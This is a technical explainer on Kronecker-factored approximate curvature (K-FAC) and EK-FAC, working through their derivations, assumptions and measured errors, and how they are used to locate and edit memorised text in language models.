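# Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC) for locating and editing stored knowledge in neural networks

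## Memorised text, curvature and weight edits: the background

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) is a method for estimating how sharply a neural network's error rises when its weights change. James Martens and Roger Grosse published it in 2015 as a way to train networks in fewer steps. Since 2025, researchers have also used it to find the weights in a trained network that carry particular knowledge, and then to change those weights. They have tried to stop language models from reproducing passages of their training text, to remove chosen material, and to add new facts while leaving other abilities intact. These uses assume that curvature, a purely geometric quantity, is related to where a network stores what it has learned, and the main question of the subject is whether that assumption is true.

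### What a model stores, and how to test for it

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately, and it consists mostly of a few large weight matrices. OLMo-2, a family of models with openly accessible training text, has three of these matrices per layer. The gate and up matrices widen the vector at each position, and the down matrix returns it to its original width. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the activations, which are the numbers that flow through the network, depend on the input. If the activations $a$ enter a matrix $W$, the output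 is the vector $Wa$.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text. A token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction to the gradient.

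Researchers generally test whether a model has memorised a passage by giving it the start of the passage and checking whether it produces the rest. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) cut sequences from OLMo-2's training data into a 64-token prefix and a 48-token suffix (the paper gives the reverse lengths for one test set). They fed the model each prefix and let it continue by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable token. A strict match requires every token of the suffix. A loose match allows up to 12 insertions, deletions or substitutions in a 48-token suffix, a quarter of its length. The loose score matters after someone edits the model, because a model that misplaces one comma fails the strict test even though it has still reproduced the passage.

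The test is a workable definition of memorisation, but it can give false positives and false negatives. A model can continue a multiplication table word for word because the table is predictable, even if it hasn't stored that copy. Greedy decoding produces only one continuation, so text that fails to match may still be stored in the weights.

Reciting a passage also differs from knowing a fact. Merullo and colleagues give the example "Paris is the capital of France". A model must have learned this fact in training, but it can use it in wordings it never saw there, whereas a memorised sequence is tied to its wording. An edit that removes recitation might therefore leave facts untouched, but this has to be measured.

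Localisation means estimating which weights, or which directions among the weights, carry a piece of knowledge. Editing means changing the weights. A successful edit does not prove that the localisation was correct, because a model can also stop reciting a text when the edit damages something else that recitation needs.

### What a change of weights costs

Put all $n$ weights of a network into one long vector $\theta$, and let an edit add a vector $d$ to it. For small $d$, the loss $L$ after the edit is approximately

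$$L(\theta+d)\;\approx\;L(\theta)+g^\top d+\tfrac12\,d^\top H d .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, an $n \times n$ matrix whose $(i, j)$ entry is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights $i$ and $j$. The term $g^\top d$ is the slope in the direction of the edit, and the last term is the curvature.

Much of the literature drops the slope term. This is legitimate at a local minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and on average for disturbances with no preferred sign, since the slope contributions of $d$ and $-d$ cancel. Neither condition is guaranteed for a language model. Training usually stops short of a minimum, and any minimum it did reach would be for the loss on the whole training mixture. The loss on twenty chosen passages, or on a fact absent from the training data, generally has a slope at the same point. The slope term shrinks in proportion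 to the edit while the curvature term shrinks with its square, so any nonzero slope term dominates when the edit is small enough.

A case with two weights shows what the curvature term does. Take a single unit with output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and let the loss be half the squared error, averaged over the data. The Hessian is then the average of the products of the inputs. Suppose that each input has a mean square of 10 and that the product $x_1x_2$ averages 9, so the inputs nearly always rise and fall together:

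$$H=\begin{pmatrix}10&9\\9&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

From the minimum, raising both weights by 0.1 increases the loss by $\tfrac12(0.1)^2(10+10+18)=0.19$. Raising the first by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 is a change of the same length, but it increases the loss by only $\tfrac12(0.1)^2(10+10-18)=0.01$, one nineteenth as much. The inputs are so alike that these opposite changes nearly cancel in the output.

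The directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are the eigenvectors of this Hessian, and the eigenvalues 19 and 1 are the curvatures along them. Neither weight is important or unimportant on its own, because the curvature depends on how the two weights change together. This is why the work on K-FAC looks for knowledge in directions and seldom in single weights.

### Hessian, Gauss–Newton and Fisher

The Hessian is hard to work with for a large network, partly because it can have negative eigenvalues away from a minimum. Researchers usually use one of two related matrices instead.

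For the first, split the computation in two. The network turns the weights and an input into scores $z$, one for each possible next token; the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $\sigma$, and the loss $\ell$ compares these with the actual token. Differentiating twice gives, for each training case,

$$H=J^\top H_\ell J+\sum_j \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}\,\nabla^2_\theta z_j .$$

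$J$ holds the rate at which each score changes with each weight, and $H_\ell$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the average of the first term alone, without the sum that contains the network's own second derivatives. Martens (2014) explains in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that this matrix never has negative curvature if the loss is convex in the scores. It equals the Hessian when the factors $\partial\ell/\partial z_j$ are zero, that is, when the network predicts every case perfectly.

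No model predicts ordinary text perfectly, but these factors still average to zero over the possible continuations if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token after each prefix. The leftover sum then vanishes in expectation. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) makes the corresponding point about the Fisher matrix, which approaches the Hessian as the model's distribution approaches the true one. It is reasonable to hope that a well-trained language model comes close to this condition on text like its training data, but less so on other text.

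The Fisher matrix has a definition of its own:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\right].$$

To estimate the Fisher matrix $F$, one feeds the model real text $x$, draws a next token $y$ from the model's own probabilities instead of using the true next token, and computes the gradient $g$ of the log-probability of $y$. The estimate is the average of $gg^\top$ over many such samples. The quantity $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, between the model's predictions before and after its weights change by $d$.

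For language models, the Fisher and Gauss–Newton matrices are equal. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) explains why in detail. With softmax and the logarithmic (cross-entropy) loss, the gradient with respect to the scores is $\sigma-e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the place of token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Averaging the outer product of this vector with itself over tokens drawn from $\sigma$ gives $\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)-\sigma\sigma^\top$. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the scores, $H_\ell$, is the same matrix, whichever token was correct. Multiplying it by $J^\top$ on the left and $J$ on the right, then averaging over the data, therefore gives both the Fisher and the Gauss–Newton matrix. The two are also equal for squared error.

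The agreement depends on drawing the tokens from the model. Many programs use the true next token instead, because training has already computed that gradient, but this produces a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. Martens shows how much the two can differ with an example that has a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $\theta^2/2$. The curvature and the Fisher are both 1 everywhere, while the empirical Fisher is $\theta^2$, which is zero at the minimum.

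Papers name the Fisher and empirical Fisher matrices inconsistently. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) includes a table of the conflicting terms, and the confusion persists. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), for example, defines "the Fisher Information Matrix" with labels from the data, so its matrix is the empirical Fisher. Merullo and colleagues describe sampling from the model, so their target is the true Fisher matrix.

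None of the three matrices fits in a computer for a model of useful size, because each has $n^2$ entries. For 7 billion weights that is about $5\times10^{19}$ numbers, or some 100 million terabytes at two bytes each. Even a single weight matrix of 4,000 by 11,000 has 44 million weights, so its block of $F$ has nearly two thousand trillion entries. One can compute the curvature along a given direction without building the matrix, using roughly as much computation as a few passes through the network. But sorting all directions from steep to flat requires the eigenvectors, and finding those requires some approximation.

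### From pruning weights to protecting them

The crudest approximation, and the first in this line of work, keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, which has one number per weight. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to shrink a network that read handwritten digits by deleting the weights that mattered least. Even for some 2,600 weights, they estimated that the Hessian would have 6.5 million entries, which they considered too many to compute. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, that the loss was close to quadratic, and that deleting several weights would raise the loss by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. The second-order expansion then reduces to one estimate per weight, $\tfrac12 h_{ii}w_i^2$, which they named its saliency.

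Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The predicted increase stayed close to the real one until about 800 weights, or 30 percent, had been deleted, and then the two diverged. Le Cun and colleagues attributed the gap to the missing off-diagonal terms and, for larger weights, to the terms beyond second order. With retraining, they could delete about 60 percent of the weights with almost no change in performance.

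In the two-weight example, if we keep only the diagonal entries, both 10, the changes $(0.1,0.1)$ and $(0.1,-0.1)$ both appear to raise the loss by 0.10. The true increases are 0.19 and 0.01, so the diagonal estimate is about half the true value in the first direction and ten times the true value in the second. This is about the worst possible error for weight editing, because the estimate no longer distinguishes the safe direction from the dangerous one.

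Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole Hessian. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes a weight and adjusts all the others to keep the increase in loss as small as possible. The estimated increase from deleting weight $q$ is then $w_q^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{qq})$. If both weights in the example start at 1, the diagonal method estimates that deleting the first increases the loss by 5. Optimal Brain Surgeon also raises the second weight from 1 to 1.9, which reduces the estimated increase to 0.95.

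Hassibi and Stork reported that the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they tried. In a nine-weight network that had learned exclusive-or (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), the diagonal method removed a weight the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage. Their own method always chose a weight that could be removed. It approximated the Hessian by the Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits the network's second derivatives, and built up the inverse of that matrix one training example at a time. This was feasible for their largest network, a text-to-speech model that they cut from 5,546 weights to 1,560, but it is infeasible for networks with billions of weights.

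Pruning uses curvature to find what one can afford to lose. The same numbers can mark what to protect. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, addressed the tendency of a network to lose an old task A while it learns a new task B. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, trains on B with a penalty for moving away from the weights $\theta^*_A$ that solved A:

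$$L_B(\theta)+\frac{c}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2 .$$

The constant $c$ sets how much the old task counts, and $F_{ii}$ is the diagonal of the Fisher matrix on task A. The penalty holds each weight near its task-A value, strongly where task A is sensitive to that weight and weakly elsewhere. On a series of digit-recognition tasks with differently shuffled pixels, a network trained without a penalty forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on all weights left too little freedom to learn the later tasks, while the Fisher-weighted penalty let the network learn them and retain the earlier ones. On sets of ten Atari games, the method let one network learn several, though it did not reach the scores of ten separate networks.

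Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether their estimate of importance caused that shortfall. They trained a network on one game and added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on the weights that the diagonal Fisher rated unimportant did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimate was informative. They then confined the noise to weights whose estimated importance was zero. In theory this should have done nothing, but it hurt the score as much as the noise that merely favoured unimportant weights. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights did not matter. The experiment does not separate the possible causes (missing off-diagonal terms, noise too large for a second-order estimate, too little data), but it is early evidence that edits can harm a model even where the estimated curvature is low.

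The diagonal is still used despite these problems because it takes little compute. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) still describes it as the common choice for elastic weight consolidation. For image-generating diffusion models, the paper proposes a matrix built from a single direction, which keeps the interactions between weights only along that direction. K-FAC discards less because it estimates how every pair of weights within each weight matrix interacts, and it stores these estimates as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices.

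## How K-FAC factorises curvature and what it assumes

K-FAC relies on replacing the average of a product in the exact Fisher matrix with the product of two averages. This greatly reduces storage but discards information that matters for finding rare content.

### Deriving the two factors

Let the weight matrix $W$ have $m$ rows and $n$ columns, so that it turns $n$ activations $a$ into $m$ outputs $s=Wa$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. It has one entry per output, so it is much shorter than the gradient over all the weights. Raising a single weight $W_{ij}$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes only the output $s_i$, which moves by $\varepsilon a_j$, and the loss then changes by about $\varepsilon g_i a_j$. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore an outer product:

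$$\nabla_W \ell = g\,a^\top .$$

The block of the Fisher matrix that belongs to $W$ has one entry for every pair of weights, namely the average product of their gradients. For the weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ that entry is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,g_i a_j\, g_k a_l\,]=\mathbb{E}[\,(g_i g_k)(a_j a_l)\,]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l]=G_{ik}A_{jl}.$$

The approximate equality is where K-FAC comes in. The output factor $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ holds the average products of gradients, and the input factor $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ holds the average products of activations. If we stack the rows of $W$ into one long vector, the same step in matrix form is

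$$F_W=\mathbb{E}\left[gg^\top\otimes aa^\top\right]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\left[gg^\top\right]\otimes\mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right]=G\otimes A .$$

The Kronecker product $G\otimes A$ replaces each entry $G_{ik}$ with the block $G_{ik}A$. Papers often write $A\otimes G$ instead. Dangel and colleagues explain that the literature tends to stack columns while software stacks rows, so the same numbers appear in a different order.

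For a single token and a single label, the block is exactly a Kronecker product. Averaging over many tokens and labels introduces error because a sum of Kronecker products is not generally a Kronecker product. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) called approximating this average by a single Kronecker product "a major approximation" and doubted that it would become exact under any realistic assumptions.

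For a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008, a typical size for the MLP of a language model with 7 billion weights, the full block has about $2.0\times10^{15}$ entries. The two factors together have $4{,}096^2+11{,}008^2$ entries, or about 138 million. At four bytes per number, the full block takes up roughly 8,100 terabytes, compared with roughly 0.55 gigabytes for the two factors.

The factors also give the eigenvectors almost for free. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and $v$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, then

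$$(G\otimes A)(u\otimes v)=(Gu)\otimes(Av)=\lambda\mu\,(u\otimes v).$$

Folded back into the shape of $W$, the vector $u\otimes v$ is the rank-one matrix $uv^\top$. This is a curvature component, and its estimated curvature is $\lambda\mu$. Adding $c\,uv^\top$ to the weights adds $c\,(v^\top a)\,u$ to the output: the layer measures how strongly its input points along $v$ and sends that amount out along $u$. The example matrix has 45 million such components, all built from 15,104 eigenvectors. Any edit $D$ to the matrix is a sum of components, and its estimated cost is

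$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i^\top D\,v_j)^2 .$$

The exact curvature along $uv^\top$ is $\mathbb{E}[(u^\top g)^2(v^\top a)^2]$, whereas K-FAC's estimate, $\lambda\mu$, is $\mathbb{E}[(u^\top g)^2]\,\mathbb{E}[(v^\top a)^2]$. They differ by the covariance of the two squares. K-FAC therefore underestimates the curvature when strong inputs along $v$ tend to come with strong gradients along $u$, and overestimates it when they tend to occur on different tokens.

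### Independent activations and gradients

People usually describe the assumption as independence between $a$ and $g$. Strictly, K-FAC needs a little less than this: products of activations must be uncorrelated with products of gradients. Martens and Grosse worked out the error for any two activations $a_1,a_2$ and gradients $g_1,g_2$:

$$\kappa(a_1,a_2,g_1,g_2)+\mathbb{E}[a_1]\,\kappa(a_2,g_1,g_2)+\mathbb{E}[a_2]\,\kappa(a_1,g_1,g_2).$$

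The $\kappa$ terms are cumulants, which measure dependence among three or more quantities beyond their means and pairwise covariances. For jointly Gaussian variables they are zero, so K-FAC would be exact. Martens and Grosse knew of no reason why real activations and gradients should be Gaussian. In a small digit-recognition network with four hidden layers of 20 units, they found a total error of 2,894, within the upper bound of 4,135 calculated from the cumulants. This supports their explanation of the error but does not show that the error is small.

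The assumption holds in some special cases. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) notes that for linear networks with squared error, K-FAC matches the Gauss–Newton matrix within each layer. This is because the average of $gg^\top$ is the same for every input and so doesn't vary with $a$. With softmax, the assumption fails even in a network of one linear layer. In a choice between two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the mean square of the gradient at each score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.99$. Tokens that the model predicts with near certainty therefore add almost nothing to $G$, although their activations count in full towards $A$. If an activation direction occurs mainly on such tokens, K-FAC multiplies it by gradients from other, less certain tokens and overestimates the curvature.

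A small example shows the opposite error. Suppose a layer receives only two inputs. Input 1 makes up 60 percent of the data, and its activation vector and output gradient are both $e_1=(1,0)$. Input 2 makes up the other 40 percent, and both of its vectors are $e_2=(0,1)$. (Sampling different labels may flip the sign of $g$, but this leaves $gg^\top$ unchanged.) Both factors are then diagonal with entries 0.6 and 0.4, and their eigenvectors are $e_1$ and $e_2$.

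| Output and input direction | True curvature | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$, $e_1$ | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| $e_1$, $e_2$ | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| $e_2$, $e_1$ | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| $e_2$, $e_2$ | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

K-FAC ranks the last component as the flattest of the four, flatter than two components that no input uses. Deleting the flattest component would remove one that 40 percent of the data depends on and keep two that could be removed with no second-order increase in loss. The total curvature is 1 in every column, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

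The error grows as the content becomes rarer. If input 2 made up only 1 percent of the data, the true curvature of its component would be 0.01, but K-FAC would give $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$. It would assign 0.0099 to each of the two unused components, 99 times as much. In general, when content has frequency $p$ and its own pair of directions, K-FAC underestimates its curvature by a factor of $1/p$.

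This matters for locating memorised text because K-FAC averages curvature over a body of data, which, as Merullo and colleagues note, emphasises directions that are consistently important. A direction that only rare text uses should rank low, since the average loss depends little on it, but K-FAC ranks it lower still and places unused pairings above it. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that K-FAC cannot represent the fact that weights which rarely activate may also rarely receive large gradients. Real layers are less tidy than the example, because thousands of tokens share directions and most pairings are partial. I expect K-FAC's ranking to be least accurate among rarely used components.

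### EK-FAC: the same directions with corrected curvatures

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, proposed a repair. Their method, EK-FAC, keeps the eigenvectors of $G$ and $A$ but replaces each product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ with a direct measurement:

$$s_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[(u_i^\top g)^2\,(v_j^\top a)^2\right].$$

This takes another pass over the data. For each token, one expresses $g$ and $a$ in the two sets of eigenvectors and multiplies each squared coordinate of $g$ by each squared coordinate of $a$. This gives one number per component, or 45 million for the example matrix, which is still fewer than the two factors contain. K-FAC builds the same table from only $m+n$ eigenvalues, so it cannot assign 0.6 and 0.4 to the used pairs in the example and zero to the others.

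EK-FAC approximates the exact block with a sum of squared errors no larger than K-FAC's. In the basis of eigenvectors that both methods use, each approximates the block by a diagonal matrix, so they have the same errors off the diagonal. EK-FAC matches the diagonal entries exactly, while K-FAC generally does not. George and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only the matrix, and that an update computed from its inverse may be no closer to the exact update.

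EK-FAC also inherits any error in the eigenvectors. If the two inputs in the example were equally common, both factors would be half the identity matrix. Every direction would then be an eigenvector, and a little sampling noise could determine which ones EK-FAC used. If these lay at 45 degrees to $e_1$ and $e_2$, EK-FAC would correctly measure a curvature of 0.25 along each of the four resulting components. But the true eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which EK-FAC would miss because each component mixes used pairs with unused ones.

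### Interactions between weight matrices

K-FAC gives each weight matrix its own pair of factors, so it normally ignores the parts of the Fisher matrix that link different weight matrices. This introduces no error for an edit to a single matrix, because the ignored parts would only multiply changes of zero. For an edit to $k$ matrices, the true second-order increase in loss can be anywhere from zero to $k$ times the sum of the increases from the separate changes, depending on whether the changes cancel or reinforce each other.

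Martens and Grosse justified dropping the links between layers only for the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which is what an optimiser needs. They argued that the gradients in one layer are most useful for predicting other gradients in the same layer, which keeps these links small in the inverse. In their digit network, the inverse had roughly that structure but the Fisher matrix itself did not. Ranking components by $\lambda\mu$ uses the Fisher matrix directly, so their argument doesn't justify adding up the effects of edits on the loss across layers. The links can also be approximated with Kronecker products, built from the activations and gradients of both layers, but storing these for every pair of weight matrices takes far more space.

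### One matrix at many token positions

The derivation above treated each token as a separate case. A transformer applies the same matrix at every position, so the gradient of a prediction is a sum, $\sum_r g_r a_r^\top$, over all the positions $r$ that influenced it. Squaring that sum gives cross terms between different positions.

Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, distinguish two ways to apply K-FAC to layers that share weights across positions. K-FAC-expand treats every position as a separate example and averages $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ over all of them. K-FAC-reduce averages the activations and sums the gradients within each sequence before forming the outer products. Expand suits a loss with one term per position, as in translation or next-token prediction, while reduce suits a model that pools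 all positions into a single prediction, such as an image classifier. Eschenhagen and colleagues proved that each variant is exact for deep linear networks in its own setting.

Attention breaks that condition in a language model, because the activations at one position also affect predictions at later positions. Suppose the same activation vector $a$ occurs at two positions, and both contribute the same gradient $g$ to a later prediction. The total gradient is $2ga^\top$, so the squared gradient is four times that of one position, but expand gives only twice, because it adds up the positions separately. If the two gradients have opposite signs, the true contribution is zero, but expand still gives twice that of one position. Reduce gives the right answer in both cases, but it would do badly on ordinary text, because averaging the activations over a whole passage erases the differences between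 its tokens.

Eschenhagen and colleagues observe that earlier work on transformers used expand without discussing the choice. They found little difference between the variants when training an image transformer and a graph network, but training speed is only a rough test of whether individual curvatures are right.

### Whose labels, and whose text

The empirical Fisher matrix, which takes its labels from the text, can differ most from the true Fisher matrix on memorised text. In the earlier example of a choice between two tokens, if the model gives the first token a probability of 0.99, the mean squared gradient at a score is 0.0099 with sampled labels. If the text always continues with the first token, as a memorised passage does, the empirical value is $0.01^2=0.0001$, which is 99 times too small. If the text continues with the second token, the empirical value is 0.98, which is 99 times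 too large. An output factor built from the text's labels therefore mostly reflects the tokens that the model gets wrong.

True labels also undermine the error formula, which depends on the gradient averaging to zero for every input, as it does when labels are sampled from the model. Martens and Grosse warn of this problem, and they found that one extra backward pass with sampled labels was enough for a good estimate. *Steering by Influence* (2026) draws the same distinction when it applies K-FAC to the up and down matrices of transformer MLPs. However, George and colleagues approximated the empirical Fisher in their experiments, as have several later studies of accuracy.

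The text matters as much as the labels, because $A$ and $G$ are averages over a sample that has to stand in for everything the model learned from. An 11,008 by 11,008 input factor estimated from 5,000 tokens has at least 6,008 eigenvalues that are exactly zero, however the model uses those directions. More text fixes this, but ten million tokens are only one in 100,000 of a trillion-token training set, so the sample will still miss most passages that occur once in training. For the directions those passages use, the estimated curvature then depends entirely on other text. A low estimate may mean that the model never uses a direction, or that the sample lacks the text for which it does.

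### Damping and the smallest eigenvalues

Many uses of K-FAC need the inverse of the Fisher matrix. Optimisers multiply the gradient by this inverse, as do influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects an output. The inverse is easy to compute, since $(G\otimes A)^{-1}=G^{-1}\otimes A^{-1}$, but it gives the most weight to the smallest eigenvalues, which are the least reliable. Sampling noise and rounding can change them by a large factor, and an approximation error that is small relative to the largest eigenvalues can be many times the size of the smallest.

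The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue before the division. Martens and Grosse found that K-FAC needed a large constant to make up for its inaccuracy, with the side effect of "washing out" small eigenvalues, which they regarded as important low-curvature directions. They got better results by adding a constant to each factor separately, which turns the eigenvalue $\lambda\mu$ into

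$$(\lambda+\alpha)(\mu+\beta)=\lambda\mu+\beta\lambda+\alpha\mu+\alpha\beta .$$

The middle terms can be much larger than the others. For example, when $\lambda=1$, $\mu=0.0001$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.01$, the undamped curvature is 0.0001. Ordinary damping with the constant $\alpha\beta$ raises it to 0.0002, while damping the factors separately raises it to 0.0102, about a hundred times the undamped value. A component with an unusual input direction and a sensitive output direction therefore no longer looks flat.

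A method that only sorts components by curvature doesn't need to invert it, so it can omit damping. It then relies on the estimated order of the smallest eigenvalues, including any errors. A method that computes an edit by dividing by the curvature must choose a damping constant, which partly determines which directions count as free to change.

### Success in training is weak evidence of accuracy

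K-FAC is known for training networks in fewer steps. That record would support using it to find knowledge if K-FAC trained networks well because it measured curvature accurately. Benzing (2022), in *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization*, tested this explanation by comparing K-FAC with natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the exact Fisher matrix. On two datasets of small images, K-FAC reached a training loss roughly 10 to 20 times lower than natural gradient descent with the Fisher matrix computed on small batches. If K-FAC worked well because it approximated the exact method, it should not have beaten that method by so much.

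Benzing then ruled out the obvious explanations. K-FAC normally averages its factors over more data, so Benzing gave both methods the same data, and K-FAC still performed better. It did so again on a training set of 1,000 images, small enough to compute the gradient and the Fisher matrix exactly. To check whether ignoring the links between layers somehow helped, Benzing trained a single-layer network, which has no such links, and the result was the same.

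Damping the factors separately did make the difference. With ordinary damping, K-FAC trained about as fast as plain stochastic gradient descent. Benzing concluded that K-FAC works because it resembles a simpler method that takes gradient steps on the outputs of neurons and uses only the input factor. Later results from a related optimiser, SOAP, are consistent with this. Yu, Heo and colleagues (*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, 2026) dropped SOAP's full output factor and kept one scale per output. On a language model with 760 million weights, their version had a validation loss of 2.796, against 2.791 for SOAP.

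These results mean that an optimiser can succeed with poor curvature estimates, especially on the output side. They do not show that K-FAC's curvatures are wrong. But a search for stored knowledge uses the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of both factors, so K-FAC's accuracy needs to be measured directly for that purpose.

### Measured accuracy

Hong and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of the approximation error, using networks small enough for the exact Hessian to be computed. They trained MLPs on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and replaced the Hessian with successively cruder approximations. To score each one, they multiplied a training gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, which would return the original gradient if the approximation were exact. The table gives each step's percentage share of the total error for a network with eight layers of 16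 units.

| Step | After 10 passes through the data | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Ignoring links between layers | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| Exact blocks to EK-FAC | 30 | 27 | 51 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60 | 58 | 41 |

In the first two columns, most of the error comes from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. Hong and colleagues stress this source of error, but in the network trained longest, which is the closest to a finished model, the larger share comes from the step from the exact block to EK-FAC, whose directions do not fit that block. Correcting the eigenvalues cannot repair this mismatch. The directions also fit less well in deeper networks, although Hong and colleagues compared only the steepest fifth of the directions, and searches for memorised text often focus on the flat ones. Their networks had no attention or shared weights,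 and they call for the work to be repeated on larger models before anyone generalises from it.

The evidence from larger models is less complete. Yu and colleagues measured the error in the K-FAC assumption while training language models and reported a relative error of 15 to 20 percent. This is encouraging, but they built their factors from the gradients of whole batches with true labels, rather than from the activations and gradients of single tokens with sampled labels. The errors could also be much larger among the smallest curvatures than the overall figure suggests.

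K-FAC can also misjudge the scale of the curvature. In *LSVD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to compress LLaVA-v1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images, by removing the parts of its weights whose loss was estimated to do the least harm. For each attention head, they divided the total curvature of the empirical Fisher block by the total that K-FAC gave. The ratio was close to 1 for some heads and approached 3 for others, even within the same layer. Because the same K-FAC value can therefore correspond to quite different amounts of harm in different heads, they stopped using it to compare components across layers and heads. They still used K-FAC within each head, but a ratio near 1 does not guarantee a correct order there, since the order is wrong in the two-input example even though the ratio is exactly 1.

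EK-FAC removes this mismatch of scale because it measures the curvature of every component directly. George and colleagues tracked one layer of a small image network during training and found that EK-FAC's eigenvalues stayed much closer to the exact ones than K-FAC's did. Part of that advantage arose because they re-estimated EK-FAC's eigenvalues at every step as the weights changed, but did not re-estimate K-FAC's. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) likewise presents EK-FAC mainly as a way to correct out-of-date estimates. The weights of a finished model no longer change, so EK-FAC's only remaining advantage there is that it corrects for dependence between activations and gradients.

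It is still unclear how much that correction helps in a language model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and tested whether influence functions could find the training sentences behind a grammatical pattern or a fact. The EK-FAC correction did not clearly improve the results, so they used plain K-FAC. However, they had first compressed the gradients, which changes the directions along which the correction acts. Finding influential sentences is also a different task from ranking directions in a weight matrix.

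## Where memorised text appears in the averaged curvature spectrum

Studies of single training examples have found that the loss curves sharply around the examples a network has memorised, but Merullo and colleagues place memorised text among the flattest directions of the weights. These findings can both be true because the earlier studies measure curvature for one example at a time, while Merullo and colleagues average it over a large body of text.

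### Curvature around a single example

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss on a training image curves as its pixels change. They changed each image slightly at random, recorded how much the gradient with respect to the pixels changed, and averaged the squared size of that gradient change over ten random changes and over all of training. To test the measure, they mislabelled a small share of the images and trained the network until it fitted the wrong labels too, which it could do only by memorising them. With 1 percent of the labels wrong, a mislabelled handwritten digit had higher curvature than a correctly labelled one in practically every pair. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this held for 91 percent of pairs, and for 84 percent when 10 percent of the labels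 were wrong.

Garg and colleagues also compared their curvature scores with Vitaly Feldman's independent measure of memorisation. This measure is how much including an example in the training set raises the probability that a network classifies that example correctly. Estimating it directly had required training thousands of networks. On CIFAR-100, the curvature scores from a single training run had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with those estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match.

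Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, then proved that, under assumptions about the stability of training, curvature limits Feldman's score:

$$|\mathrm{mem}|\;\le\;\frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Curv}]+c .$$

Here $L$ is the largest possible loss, and the curvature is that of a network trained without the example. If the offset $c$ is small, low curvature rules out strong memorisation, but high curvature does not establish it. Parts of the offset grow with the size of the training set, so the bound may be loose. Ravikumar and colleagues nevertheless found a roughly linear relationship between curvature and memorisation in their experiments.

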